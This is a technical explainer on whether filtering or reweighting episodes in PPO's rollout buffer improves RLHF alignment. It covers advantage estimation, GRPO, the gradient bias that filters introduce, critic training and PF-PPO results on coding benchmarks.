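# Filtering the rollout buffer in PPO: does discarding low-value responses improve language-model alignment?

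## How PPO learns from a buffer of sampled responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and this reward model then scores new answers while the language model trains. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The algorithm most closely associated with RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

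In each round of PPO, the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make better responses more likely and worse ones less likely. The batch is held in a temporary store called the rollout buffer, and standard PPO trains on all of it. Some newer methods remove part of the buffer before the update (filtering), or keep all of it but give some responses more weight (reweighting). Whether filtering improves alignment, and not just training speed or scores, depends on what the discarded responses would have contributed.

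### Filling the buffer

A buffer might contain 64 prompts with eight responses each, and PPO might make two passes over it. An episode is one prompt with one complete response, so this buffer holds 512 episodes. These are ordinary sizes. OpenAI used batches of 512 with a single pass for InstructGPT, and *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, chose 512 with two passes. Using eight responses per prompt follows the advice of *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), where 1,024 questions with eight solutions each gave higher accuracy than 8,192 questions with one. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, uses a larger buffer, collecting 1,280 episodes per round and making four passes over them.

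Once the policy has written its 512 responses, the reward model gives each one a single number, $R(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The reward model learned to do this from comparisons, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Only differences between responses to the same prompt enter this loss. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave it unchanged, so nothing in the training fixes how a score of 0.3 on one prompt compares with 0.3 on another. (This matters as soon as someone proposes to discard everything below a threshold.)

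The score alone would be a dangerous thing to maximize, because the policy can drift towards text that the reward model overrates. PPO for language models therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, set out the usual token-by-token form:

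$$r_t = -\beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\right] + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R(x,y)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $T$ is its last position. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens before $y_t$. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ equals one at the last token and zero elsewhere, so the penalty applies at every token but the score is added only at the last one.

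Suppose a response scores 1.2, and its log-probability is 6 higher under the policy than under the reference model. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Ivison and colleagues mostly used, the penalty is 0.3 and the total reward is 0.9. With InstructGPT's $\beta=0.02$, the total would be 1.08. A filter can therefore rank episodes differently depending on whether it uses the raw score or the penalized reward.

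### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 0.9 may be excellent for a hard prompt but poor for an easy one, so PPO needs a baseline. This comes from the critic, a network that uses the prompt and the response so far to predict the total reward still to come. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave the critic its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training, and initialized it from the reward model. The critic learns alongside the policy by minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the returns that follow.

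The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the estimator that PPO normally uses:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$, and it is zero after the response ends. $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at that token, which equals the reward received plus the new prediction minus the old one. The sum runs over the current token and all later ones, indexed by $l$. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, though language-model training normally sets it to 1. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the sum gives to later errors.

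For example, suppose a three-token response has a final score of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 before the three tokens. Ignoring the KL penalty, the surprises are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantages are about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.60. The second token lowered the critic's prediction but still receives a positive advantage because the response ended well.

With $\lambda=1$, the advantage estimate is the actual return minus the critic's prediction, which is noisy but unbiased however poor the critic is. Lower values reduce the noise but introduce bias wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda=0.95$, the advantages of early tokens in a long response depend almost wholly on the critic's intermediate predictions, because the prediction error at the final token has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. The critic's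 mistakes also affect any filter that ranks episodes by advantage.

The critic's mistakes can destabilize training. When Ivison and colleagues increased their prompt batch from 64 to 512, training became badly unstable, and they traced this to a critic that had not learned fast enough to supply reliable advantages. They restored stability by recomputing predictions and log-probabilities for each minibatch.

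Many implementations then whiten the advantages, rescaling them to zero mean and unit variance. *AlpacaFarm* does this over the whole buffer because whitening within small minibatches made its training unstable. The weight of each episode therefore depends partly on the other 511 in the buffer.

### The clipped loss

With advantages in hand, PPO updates the policy by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = -\,\hat{\mathbb E}_t\!\left[\min\!\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

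Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's current weights, and $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ denotes the average over the tokens in a minibatch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, its loss becomes constant once its probability rises above 0.12, so it stops contributing to the gradient. If its advantage is negative, the same happens once its probability falls below 0.08. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the `min` preserves the gradient so that later steps can correct the error. PPO therefore already drops some tokens from the gradient, but only after their probabilities have moved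 far enough.

Clipping makes reuse of the buffer tolerable. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tested variants on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

In the running example, minibatches of 64 episodes give eight gradient steps per pass, or 16 over the two passes. PPO then empties the buffer, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the next round begins with fresh responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) contrasts this with the replay buffers of other reinforcement learning algorithms, which keep millions of old steps and draw on them repeatedly. A PPO episode can influence the policy in only one round, so a filter that discards it removes it permanently.

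Roitman gives three to ten passes as typical, but Ivison and colleagues found that more than one destabilized their runs, so they used one. Generating the responses took more than 95% of their training time, while Roitman puts the figure at 60–70%. A filter that acts after generation can shorten only the remaining time. Discarding half the buffer would have shortened each of Ivison and colleagues' rounds by at most 2.5%, so any larger speed-up would have to come from needing fewer rounds.

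### GRPO, a relative without a critic

Much recent evidence on filtering comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the critic. Its baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it, the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

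where $r_i$ is that response's reward, and every token in the response receives the same value. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every numerator is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing about which answer to prefer. The standard version puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and many recent reasoning runs leave it out altogether. Results from such runs need some care when carried over to RLHF, where the reward is a learned and fallible score and the penalty is part of the defence against exploiting it.

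### What the theory guarantees

PPO rests on an older result. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple update built from sampled actions and their rewards follows the gradient of expected reward. The derivation is short. Expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Differentiating it, and using the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, gives

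$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy itself. This average points in a direction that increases the objective, but the contribution from any single response may not.

A policy with only two possible answers illustrates the difference between one sample's gradient and the average. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1, answer B earns 0.5, the policy chooses each half the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. Sampling A contributes +0.5 to the gradient. Sampling B contributes −0.25, because B's reward is positive and the update makes B more likely. Each sample of B therefore moves the policy away from the better answer, but the average gradient is +0.125, which favors A.

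Subtracting a baseline of 0.75 from both rewards makes each draw contribute +0.125, so the average is the same and both samples point in the right direction. A baseline that depends only on the prompt never changes the average, because the terms it adds cancel in expectation, and a good one makes the contributions vary much less from sample to sample. In a real network, the baseline is imperfect and all prompts share the same weights, so many episodes will still push the weights in unhelpful directions.

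*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) describes standard PPO as assuming that every episode in the buffer provides a beneficial signal. Filtering methods test this assumption. The description is fair in practice, since PPO trains on all 512 episodes, but it overstates what the theory requires. The theory needs the samples to represent the policy's own distribution, and individual samples can be bad. So finding harmful episodes in a buffer does not by itself show that PPO is working incorrectly, and removing episodes based on their outcomes changes the average that the theory describes.

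The guarantee is also weaker for PPO than for the plain policy gradient. An inaccurate critic biases the advantages when $\lambda<1$. After the first gradient step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, and the clipped loss only partly corrects for this. Roitman's summary that clipping yields "monotonic improvement with probability 1" is too strong. Schulman and colleagues show that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped one, which does not guarantee that each update improves the policy. Ivison and colleagues saw some longer runs collapse entirely. The gradient is also that of the expected reward model score minus the KL penalty, so if the scores don't match what people want, even a perfect gradient estimate optimizes the wrong objective.

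### Three meanings of "low-value"

In proposals to drop low-value episodes, "low-value" has at least three meanings. It can mean that an episode has a low reward, that it carries little information (its advantage is near zero), or that it has a harmful influence (training on it moves the policy away from some chosen target). These properties often overlap, which makes them easy to confuse, but three invented episodes from the example buffer show how they differ.

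In one episode, the prompt asks for the safe dose of a common medicine and the policy makes up a number. The reward model scores the response −2.0 where the critic predicted 0.8, so its response-level advantage is about −2.8, perhaps the largest in magnitude in the buffer. The episode is highly informative, and training on it makes the invented dose less likely, which is needed if the goal is careful medical answers. A filter on reward would discard it because its reward is among the lowest in the buffer.

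Another prompt is "What is seven times eight?" All eight responses are correct and score 1, the critic predicted 0.99, and the advantage is 0.01. The policy learns almost nothing from these responses even though they earn the maximum reward. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) selects prompts by how much the policy can learn from them. It samples a few pilot responses per prompt, skips the prompt if more than 75% succeed, and defers it if fewer than 12.5% do. No single cut-off on reward could reproduce this, because the skipped prompts have high average rewards and the deferred ones have low averages. PPO's token-level advantages add a complication, because a response's average advantage can be close to zero when strongly positive and strongly negative tokens cancel out.

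The remaining episode is a word problem in which the policy makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The final answer is right, so the reward is 1, and the critic predicted 0.3, so the advantage is 0.7. Filters on reward or on information would both keep the episode, and the update would make the faulty reasoning more likely. Shu and colleagues describe such cases, in which the model reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Their method, I-PPO, tries to detect them with an influence score, which uses gradients to estimate whether an episode pushes the policy toward or away from human-written solutions. The result depends on the choice of target, since this episode may well count as harmful when measured against those solutions but could count as helpful when measured against the share of correct final answers on similar problems.

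## What removing episodes does to the learning signal

Standard PPO would train on all three of those invented episodes, while a filter would withhold at least one. To see what that does, let $k(x,y)$ be 1 for an episode the filter keeps and 0 for one it drops. Leaving clipping aside, the expected update becomes

$$g_k=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[k(x,y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

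where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response. Because $k$ multiplies $A$, dropping an episode has the same effect on this average as keeping it and setting its advantage to zero. The made-up medicine dose, with its advantage of −2.8, would count as a response that went exactly as the critic predicted.

Removing responses whose advantage is close to zero therefore changes the expected gradient little. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves this for groups of responses to the same prompt. Dropping a response with zero advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a response whose advantage is within $\tau$ of zero contributes at most a constant times $\tau$ to it.

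### Filters that ignore the response

Dropping episodes at random shrinks the expected sum of the gradients but doesn't change its direction. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, note that training on a random subset of $m$ responses gives the same expected update as generating only $m$ in the first place. Dropping episodes does add noise, and keeping half of them multiplies the standard error of the average gradient by about 1.4.

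A filter that looks only at the prompt also leaves each prompt's gradient intact but changes how much each prompt counts. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that if prompts come from a distribution $d(x)$ and the filter keeps them in proportion to a weight $w(x)$, the policy trains on a distribution proportional to $w(x)\,d(x)$. Many such filters choose prompts by the policy's current success rate, so the weights shift as the policy improves. If a filter removes a prompt permanently, the policy can get worse at it without anyone noticing.

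### Filters that depend on the response

For a given prompt, let $s$ be the probability that the filter keeps a response, $m$ the mean reward of the responses it keeps, and $b$ the baseline. If the rule for keeping responses stays fixed during the update, then

$$\mathbb E_y\!\left[k\,(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi\right]=\nabla(sm)-b\,\nabla s=s\,\nabla m+(m-b)\,\nabla s$$

The first equality applies Williams's identity twice, once with $kR$ in place of the reward and once with $k$. The term $s\,\nabla m$ improves quality among the responses that pass the filter. The term $(m-b)\,\nabla s$ makes passing the filter more likely if those responses beat the baseline on average. This algebra holds for any fixed filtering rule. *EasyPPO* (2026) splits the update this way for a filter that drops responses cut off by the length limit, where the second term trains the policy to stay within that limit.

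Suppose that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that the policy succeeds with probability $p$, and that the baseline is exactly $p$. If the filter drops every failure, then $s=p$ and $m=1$. Since $m$ can't change, only the second term remains, and the update is $(1-p)\nabla p$. If the filter drops every success instead, then $s=1-p$ and $m=0$, and the update is $p\,\nabla p$. The two add up to $\nabla p$, the full gradient. (These factors are a direct calculation, not a published result.)

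So for a single prompt, both filters push the policy in the right direction on average, but less strongly. They distort the balance between prompts, whose gradients update the same weights. Discarding failures keeps 75% of the gradient for a prompt with $p=0.25$ but only 10% for a prompt with $p=0.9$.

Training code usually averages over the episodes that remain, which changes the factors again. If it averages within each prompt, it divides by the share kept, and $(1-p)$ becomes $(1-p)/p$. This is 3 at $p=0.25$ and 0.11 at $p=0.9$, so the harder prompt counts 27 times as much as the easier one. If it averages over the whole buffer, every prompt has the same divisor and the ratio stays at 7.5. Easy prompts lose influence either way, but how quickly depends on the averaging method, which papers rarely discuss.

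The factor of 3 assumes many responses per prompt. With eight responses, all fail about 10% of the time at $p=0.25$, which leaves nothing to average and lowers the factor to 2.7. The same effect keeps very hard prompts from dominating. At $p=0.01$ the formula gives 99, but with eight responses the factor is only about 7.6.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a general way to interpret such factors. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards, common algorithms all maximize some increasing function $h(p)$ of the success probability $p$, and the factor on each prompt's gradient is the slope of that function. The plain policy gradient maximizes $p$ itself, and GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of $\sqrt p$. Rejection sampling, which trains with equal weight on the correct responses and ignores the rest, approximately maximizes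 $\log p$. *RL2ML* (2026) uses the identity behind the rejection sampling result, that the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over successes equals $\nabla\log p$. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes training on successes as imitation, in which the policy copies what it does when it succeeds.

Dropping failures gives the slope $1-p$, which is the derivative of $h(p)=p-p^2/2$, half the probability that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. Dropping successes gives the slope $p$, the derivative of $p^2/2$, which is half the probability that both succeed. The first filter therefore trains the policy to get each problem right at least once in two tries and the second trains it to be right both times, whereas a user who asks once cares about $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

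Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$. They also note that a model flexible enough to answer every prompt perfectly would reach the same solution under all of them. Real training runs stop well short of that, so the choice of function affects which prompts improve first and which one does worse when two conflict.

Dropping successes causes a further problem when they are rare. At a success rate of $p=0.01$, each failure has an advantage of −0.01 and provides almost no learning signal, while the one success in a hundred, with an advantage of 0.99, is discarded. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a version of this problem "blindness to success". It studies training on only the worst-scoring share of episodes, a method used to avoid disasters. If those episodes are all equally bad, the gradient is zero and the policy can remain stuck,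 no matter how well some of the discarded episodes went.

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal without discarding any episodes. They cap the high returns instead, and prove that the right cap leaves the best policy unchanged. In a maze task with continuous movement, all six of their runs found that policy, compared with two of six for a version of PPO trained only on the worst episodes. These are small control problems, but the results suggest that an objective that seems to require filtering may not need it.

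### Graded rewards

A reward model gives graded scores, and then a filter can change the direction of the update even for a single prompt. Take three equally likely responses with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable logit for each. The baseline is the mean reward, 0.533, so the advantages are 0.467, 0.067 and −0.533. The expected gradient on each logit is the response's probability times the difference between its own $kA$ and the average $kA$. The table gives the result for each possible omission. The last column compares the immediate gain in expected reward from a small step with the gain from the full gradient at the same learning rate. (This example, too, is a direct calculation.)

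| Response dropped | Gradient on the three logits | Angle from full gradient | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.156, 0.022, −0.178) | 0° | 100% |
| Middle (0.6) | (0.163, 0.007, −0.170) | 4° | 99% |
| Worst (0) | (0.096, −0.037, −0.059) | 29° | 44% |
| Best (1) | (0.052, 0.074, −0.126) | 29° | 57% |

Dropping the middle response barely matters, because its advantage, 0.067, is nearly zero. Dropping the worst response makes the middle one lose probability, even though the middle one is better than average. Probabilities must sum to one, so a response gains probability only if its push exceeds the average push. Removing the large negative push on the worst response raises that average above 0.067.

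Dropping the best response makes the mediocre one gain the most. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a related failure when training on mostly bad samples with their own average reward as the baseline. The model quickly learned to write responses that were bad but not the worst.

Many filters keep a fixed percentage of each batch, such as the top quarter, so the cut-off moves as the policy changes. *Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) shows that training on the top share of samples maximizes the mean reward within that share, and that the correct baseline is the cut-off, not the overall mean. When used to search for formulas that fit data, the method recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs across 12 test problems, compared with 46.7% for the standard policy gradient.

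On the test problem examined in detail, however, the average reward over all samples was lower than under standard training. That trade-off is worthwhile when searching for a formula, because one excellent sample is enough, but less so for an assistant, whose users mostly see typical responses.

### When the bias is worth paying for

A filter can still help if the scores it removes are unreliable enough. In the three-response example, dropping the middle response replaces its true advantage of 0.067 with zero, an error of 0.067. Keeping it introduces the reward model's error instead, so zero is the better estimate when that error is typically larger than 0.067. (If the baseline comes from the same noisy scores, the threshold rises slightly, to 0.071.) The worst response has an advantage of −0.533, so the scores would have to be much less accurate before dropping it helped.

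The benefit of filtering also depends on whether the reward model's errors average out. Suppose its error on middling responses is typically 0.3. The filter's own error is 0.067 regardless of the amount of data, so filtering is much more accurate on a single response. But if the reward model's errors are independent, they average down to about 0.03 over 100 similar responses, and the full gradient becomes more accurate. If the reward model instead overrates a whole style of answer, its errors are all in the same direction and don't average out, so filtering keeps its advantage. The case for filtering is therefore strongest with small batches or shared errors, and it requires knowing where the errors are.

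Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, accept the bias because they found that, on coding problems, their reward model was more reliable when it gave high or low scores than when it gave moderate ones. Filtering out moderate scores removes the noisiest ones and, as in the table, often those with the smallest advantages.

*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) offers a minimum standard for biased gradient estimates, that the expected estimate should lie within 90° of the true gradient. Below that angle, a small enough step still increases the expected reward. All three omissions in the table meet this standard, but it is weak, since two gradients 29° apart can lead to quite different policies after hundreds of rounds.

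### What the critic learns from filtered data

This section has so far assumed an exact baseline. In PPO, the baseline comes from the critic, which is trained on the same buffer, so the designer must decide whether to filter the critic's training data too.

Suppose the filter drops all failures before either network trains. The critic then trains only on successes, so it learns to predict 1 for every prompt. With the critic's prediction as the baseline $b$, the policy update is $(1-b)\nabla p$, which vanishes as $b$ approaches 1. If the critic starts at 0.25 and closes half the remaining gap each round, the advantage of a success falls from 0.75 to 0.38, 0.19 and 0.09. Learning stalls even if the policy still fails often. Similarly, if the critic trains only on failures, its predictions and the advantages both shrink to zero.

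With graded rewards, a critic trained only on kept episodes learns their mean reward, so $b=m$ and the term $(m-b)\nabla s$ disappears. *EasyPPO* applies this reasoning to cut-off responses. If both the policy and critic losses exclude them, training maximizes the reward among responses that already finish in time and gives the policy no direct incentive to finish more often. If only the policy loss excludes them, the critic still learns that some responses earn little because they are cut off, so finishing in time earns more than the critic predicts.

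The natural remedy is to train the critic on the whole buffer and filter only the policy's loss. *Biased Estimates of Advantages over Path Ensembles* (2019) made a similar choice on simulated robots and Atari games, using deliberately biased advantages for the policy but updating the critic with the normal ones. The critic must still process every episode, however, so filtering saves less computation. The PPO variant that did poorly in the maze trained its critic only on the worst episodes, so the critic may have contributed to its failures, along with the discarded successes.

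### Normalizing before or after the filter

GRPO has no critic, but filtering can distort its group average in the same way. Take the earlier group of eight answers, two of them correct, and suppose a filter keeps both correct answers and two of the wrong ones. If the code normalizes before filtering, the kept advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, as before. If it normalizes afterwards, the four remaining answers have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages become 1 and −1, which gives each wrong answer as much weight in the update as each correct one.

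Xu and colleagues compared normalizing advantages before and after applying a filter that selects the responses with the most varied rewards. Normalizing after the filter gave higher accuracy on grade-school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. They suspect this is because the kept advantages then sum to zero.

That result doesn't carry over to every filter. If the filter keeps only the two correct answers, normalizing afterwards gives both an advantage of zero, and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Whitening a whole PPO buffer after filtering can even penalize correct answers. Suppose a filter keeps only successes, in equal numbers from a prompt with $p=0.9$ and a prompt with $p=0.25$. Their advantages are 0.1 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.425. Whitening subtracts that mean and rescales, which gives the correct answers to the easier prompt an advantage of −1,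 so the update makes them less likely. Whitening before the filter would have kept both advantages positive.

### What PPO's ratio leaves out

As Lambert explains, PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ comes from importance sampling, a way of reweighting samples from one distribution to estimate an average over another. The ratio corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the responses, but not for the filter's selection of them. On the first gradient step every ratio is exactly 1, whether the filter kept all 512 episodes or ten, so clipping does not protect against an overly selective filter. Zhang and colleagues leave the ratio unchanged and treat the kept responses as if a filtered policy had generated them.

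Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, supply the missing correction for GRPO. Their method drops a response $y$ with some probability $P(y)$ below 1, and multiplies the gradient of each response it keeps by

$$\gamma(y)=\frac{C}{1-P(y)}$$

where $C$ is the share of responses kept. If the method drops half of the responses with small advantages, each survivor among them counts double relative to the rest, and the expected gradient is the same as without pruning. The price is some extra noise, but little of it, because only responses with below-average absolute advantages are candidates for removal. The proof leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

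The correction doesn't work for a hard filter. If the filter always discards some kind of response, $P(y)=1$ and the formula divides by zero. Reweighting the surviving episodes can't replace the missing ones. A designer who wants to follow the original objective has to keep responses of every kind at least occasionally.

In RLHF, PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so removing an episode from the buffer also removes its penalty. If a filter tends to drop the responses that have drifted furthest from the reference model, the policy loses the signal that would discourage them. Applying the penalty as a separate loss over all episodes, including the removed ones, would avoid this.

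### Fewer episodes, fewer steps

Filtering also changes the amount of training, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Dropping half of the 512 episodes in the running example cuts the gradient steps per round from 16 to eight. There are three ways to get back to 16, but each changes something else. Halving the minibatch size makes each step noisier. Doubling the number of passes reuses the same responses more, which destabilized training for Ivison and colleagues. Generating 1,024 responses and keeping 512 preserves both the steps and the batch size but doubles the number of responses to generate.

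Mead and colleagues faced this choice when they compared their capping method with methods that discard episodes. They fixed the total number of environment steps and gave the discarding methods either smaller batches or fewer updates, whichever worked better. In a driving task, capping used 400 updates with 1,000 environment steps each, and the PPO variant used 200 updates with 2,000 each.

Discarding episodes can leave PPO with fewer or smaller updates. A filtered run can therefore beat an unfiltered one just because those updates suited the learning rate better, particularly where PPO was close to unstable. It can also lose because it took too few steps, even if the filter chose episodes well. A control run that discards the same share of episodes at random, with everything else unchanged, separates the effect of the selection from the effect of having less data.

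Gholipour and colleagues describe a similar control for ESPO, a method that stops unpromising responses before they finish. ESPO scored 46.28% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while stopping responses at random at the same rate gave 42.4%. The difference of about four points is evidence that ESPO stopped the right responses. Among the methods they surveyed for limiting or stopping generation early, only ESPO had a reported control of this kind.

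## Filtering by the reward model's score

The simplest filters use only the reward model's score, which PPO already has for every response. Zhang and colleagues presented one such filter, Policy Filtration for PPO (PF-PPO), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Its successful versions favor the highest-scoring response to each prompt but also keep some low-scoring ones. A version that kept only the highest-scoring response did worse than using no filter.

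### Ranking and sampling

For each prompt, the policy writes $N$ responses, and PF-PPO ranks them by score. It then draws responses for the update, using a weight for each rank. Zhang and colleagues tried three sets of weights, given here from the best response to the worst:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{best-of-}N&: (1,\,0,\,\dots,\,0)\\
\text{best-random}&: \left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{1}{2(N-1)},\ \dots,\ \tfrac{1}{2(N-1)}\right)\\
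\text{best-worst}&: \left(\tfrac12,\,0,\,\dots,\,0,\,\tfrac12\right)
\end{aligned}$$

With eight responses per prompt, as in the running example, best-random picks the top response half the time and each of the other seven about 7% of the time. Both the policy and the critic then train on the selected responses with ordinary PPO.

The experiments generated $N=5$ responses per prompt and kept two on average. That cut the training passes through the policy and critic by 60%, but PF-PPO still had to generate and score all five.

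### Why middling scores are suspect

PF-PPO is based on the observation that reward models are less reliable at moderate scores than at high or low ones. Zhang and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write ten solutions to each of the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. They grouped solutions with similar reward scores, computed the share of each group that was correct, and repeated the process ten times. This share was consistent across repetitions at high and low scores but varied at moderate scores. The same pattern appeared on two other coding benchmarks and two Chinese maths benchmarks.

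Some of this pattern would appear even with an ideal reward model. In a group of 100 solutions, the standard error of the measured pass rate is about 2 points when the true rate is 95% and 5 points when it is 50%. If scores track pass rates at all, the measured rates will vary most in the groups with middling scores. A middling score can be right on average, with half of such solutions passing, and still be a poor guide to whether any single solution passes. These errors tend to average out over many responses, which weakens the case for removing those responses.

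The paper's examples of reward model mistakes come from both ends of the scale. One problem asks for code that writes a fraction as a decimal, with parentheses around any repeating digits. A wrong solution that mixed two valid approaches received a high score. It stored the decimal point in its list of digits but did not account for it when placing the parenthesis, an error that Zhang and colleagues say even GPT-4 can hardly spot. A correct solution received a low score, apparently because it packed several operations into one line. PF-PPO favors extreme scores, so it would tend to keep both solutions and push the policy the wrong way on each.

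### Predicting which filter will work

To choose a filter before training, Zhang and colleagues use the coefficient of determination, $R^2$. They apply each filter to a sample of responses, group the survivors by reward, and fit a straight line that predicts each group's true score from its reward:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{E_{\text{line}}}{E_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{line}}$ is the total squared error, over all groups, from using the line to predict each group's true score, and $E_{\text{mean}}$ is the total squared error from predicting the average true score for every group. A value of 1 means the rewards predict the true scores perfectly.

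For the coding model before reinforcement learning, $R^2$ was 0.886 with no filter, 0.454 with best-of-$N$, 0.922 with best-random and 0.952 with best-worst. Checkpoints from the middle and end of a PPO run gave similar values, so a measurement made before training seems to stay informative. But a second table in the paper lists best-random at 0.841 for the same starting model, which is below the unfiltered value instead of above it. A designer who relied on that figure would have rejected best-random, which did best on two of the three coding benchmarks after training.

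$R^2$ depends on how widely the kept rewards are spread as well as how accurate they are. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each prompt has five responses, and the true score equals the reward plus noise of the same size at every reward level. If the unfiltered $R^2$ is 0.886, then best-of-$N$ has 0.65, best-random 0.89 and best-worst 0.92. (This is a direct calculation, not a published result.) The order matches the paper's first table, although no score in this example is more reliable than any other. Best-of-$N$ has the lowest $R^2$ because its rewards lie close together, which leaves little variation for the line to explain.

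$R^2$ is more useful for identifying bad filters than for ranking good ones. Zhang and colleagues report $R^2$ and HumanEval accuracy for 11 training methods, with a correlation of 0.80 between them. Most of that correlation comes from the three methods with the lowest $R^2$. Among the eight methods with $R^2$ above 0.8, the correlation is −0.28 using the lower figure for best-random and 0.35 using the higher one.

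The criterion also needs true scores for a sample of responses. For code, these are easy to get from test cases, but for open-ended conversation a designer would have to collect new human ratings.

### Results on coding problems

The main experiments used DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter coding model. The benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP (378 Python problems), and 160 harder problems that Zhang and colleagues collected from LeetCode programming contests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

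| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, all five responses per prompt | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-$N$ | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The fair baseline for PF-PPO is PPO trained on all five responses per prompt, because PF-PPO also generates five. The one-response version used five times as many prompts per round, so all the methods generated the same number of responses. On LeetCode, using five responses per prompt instead of one raised accuracy by 4.6 points without any filter, and best-random filtering added another 3.2.

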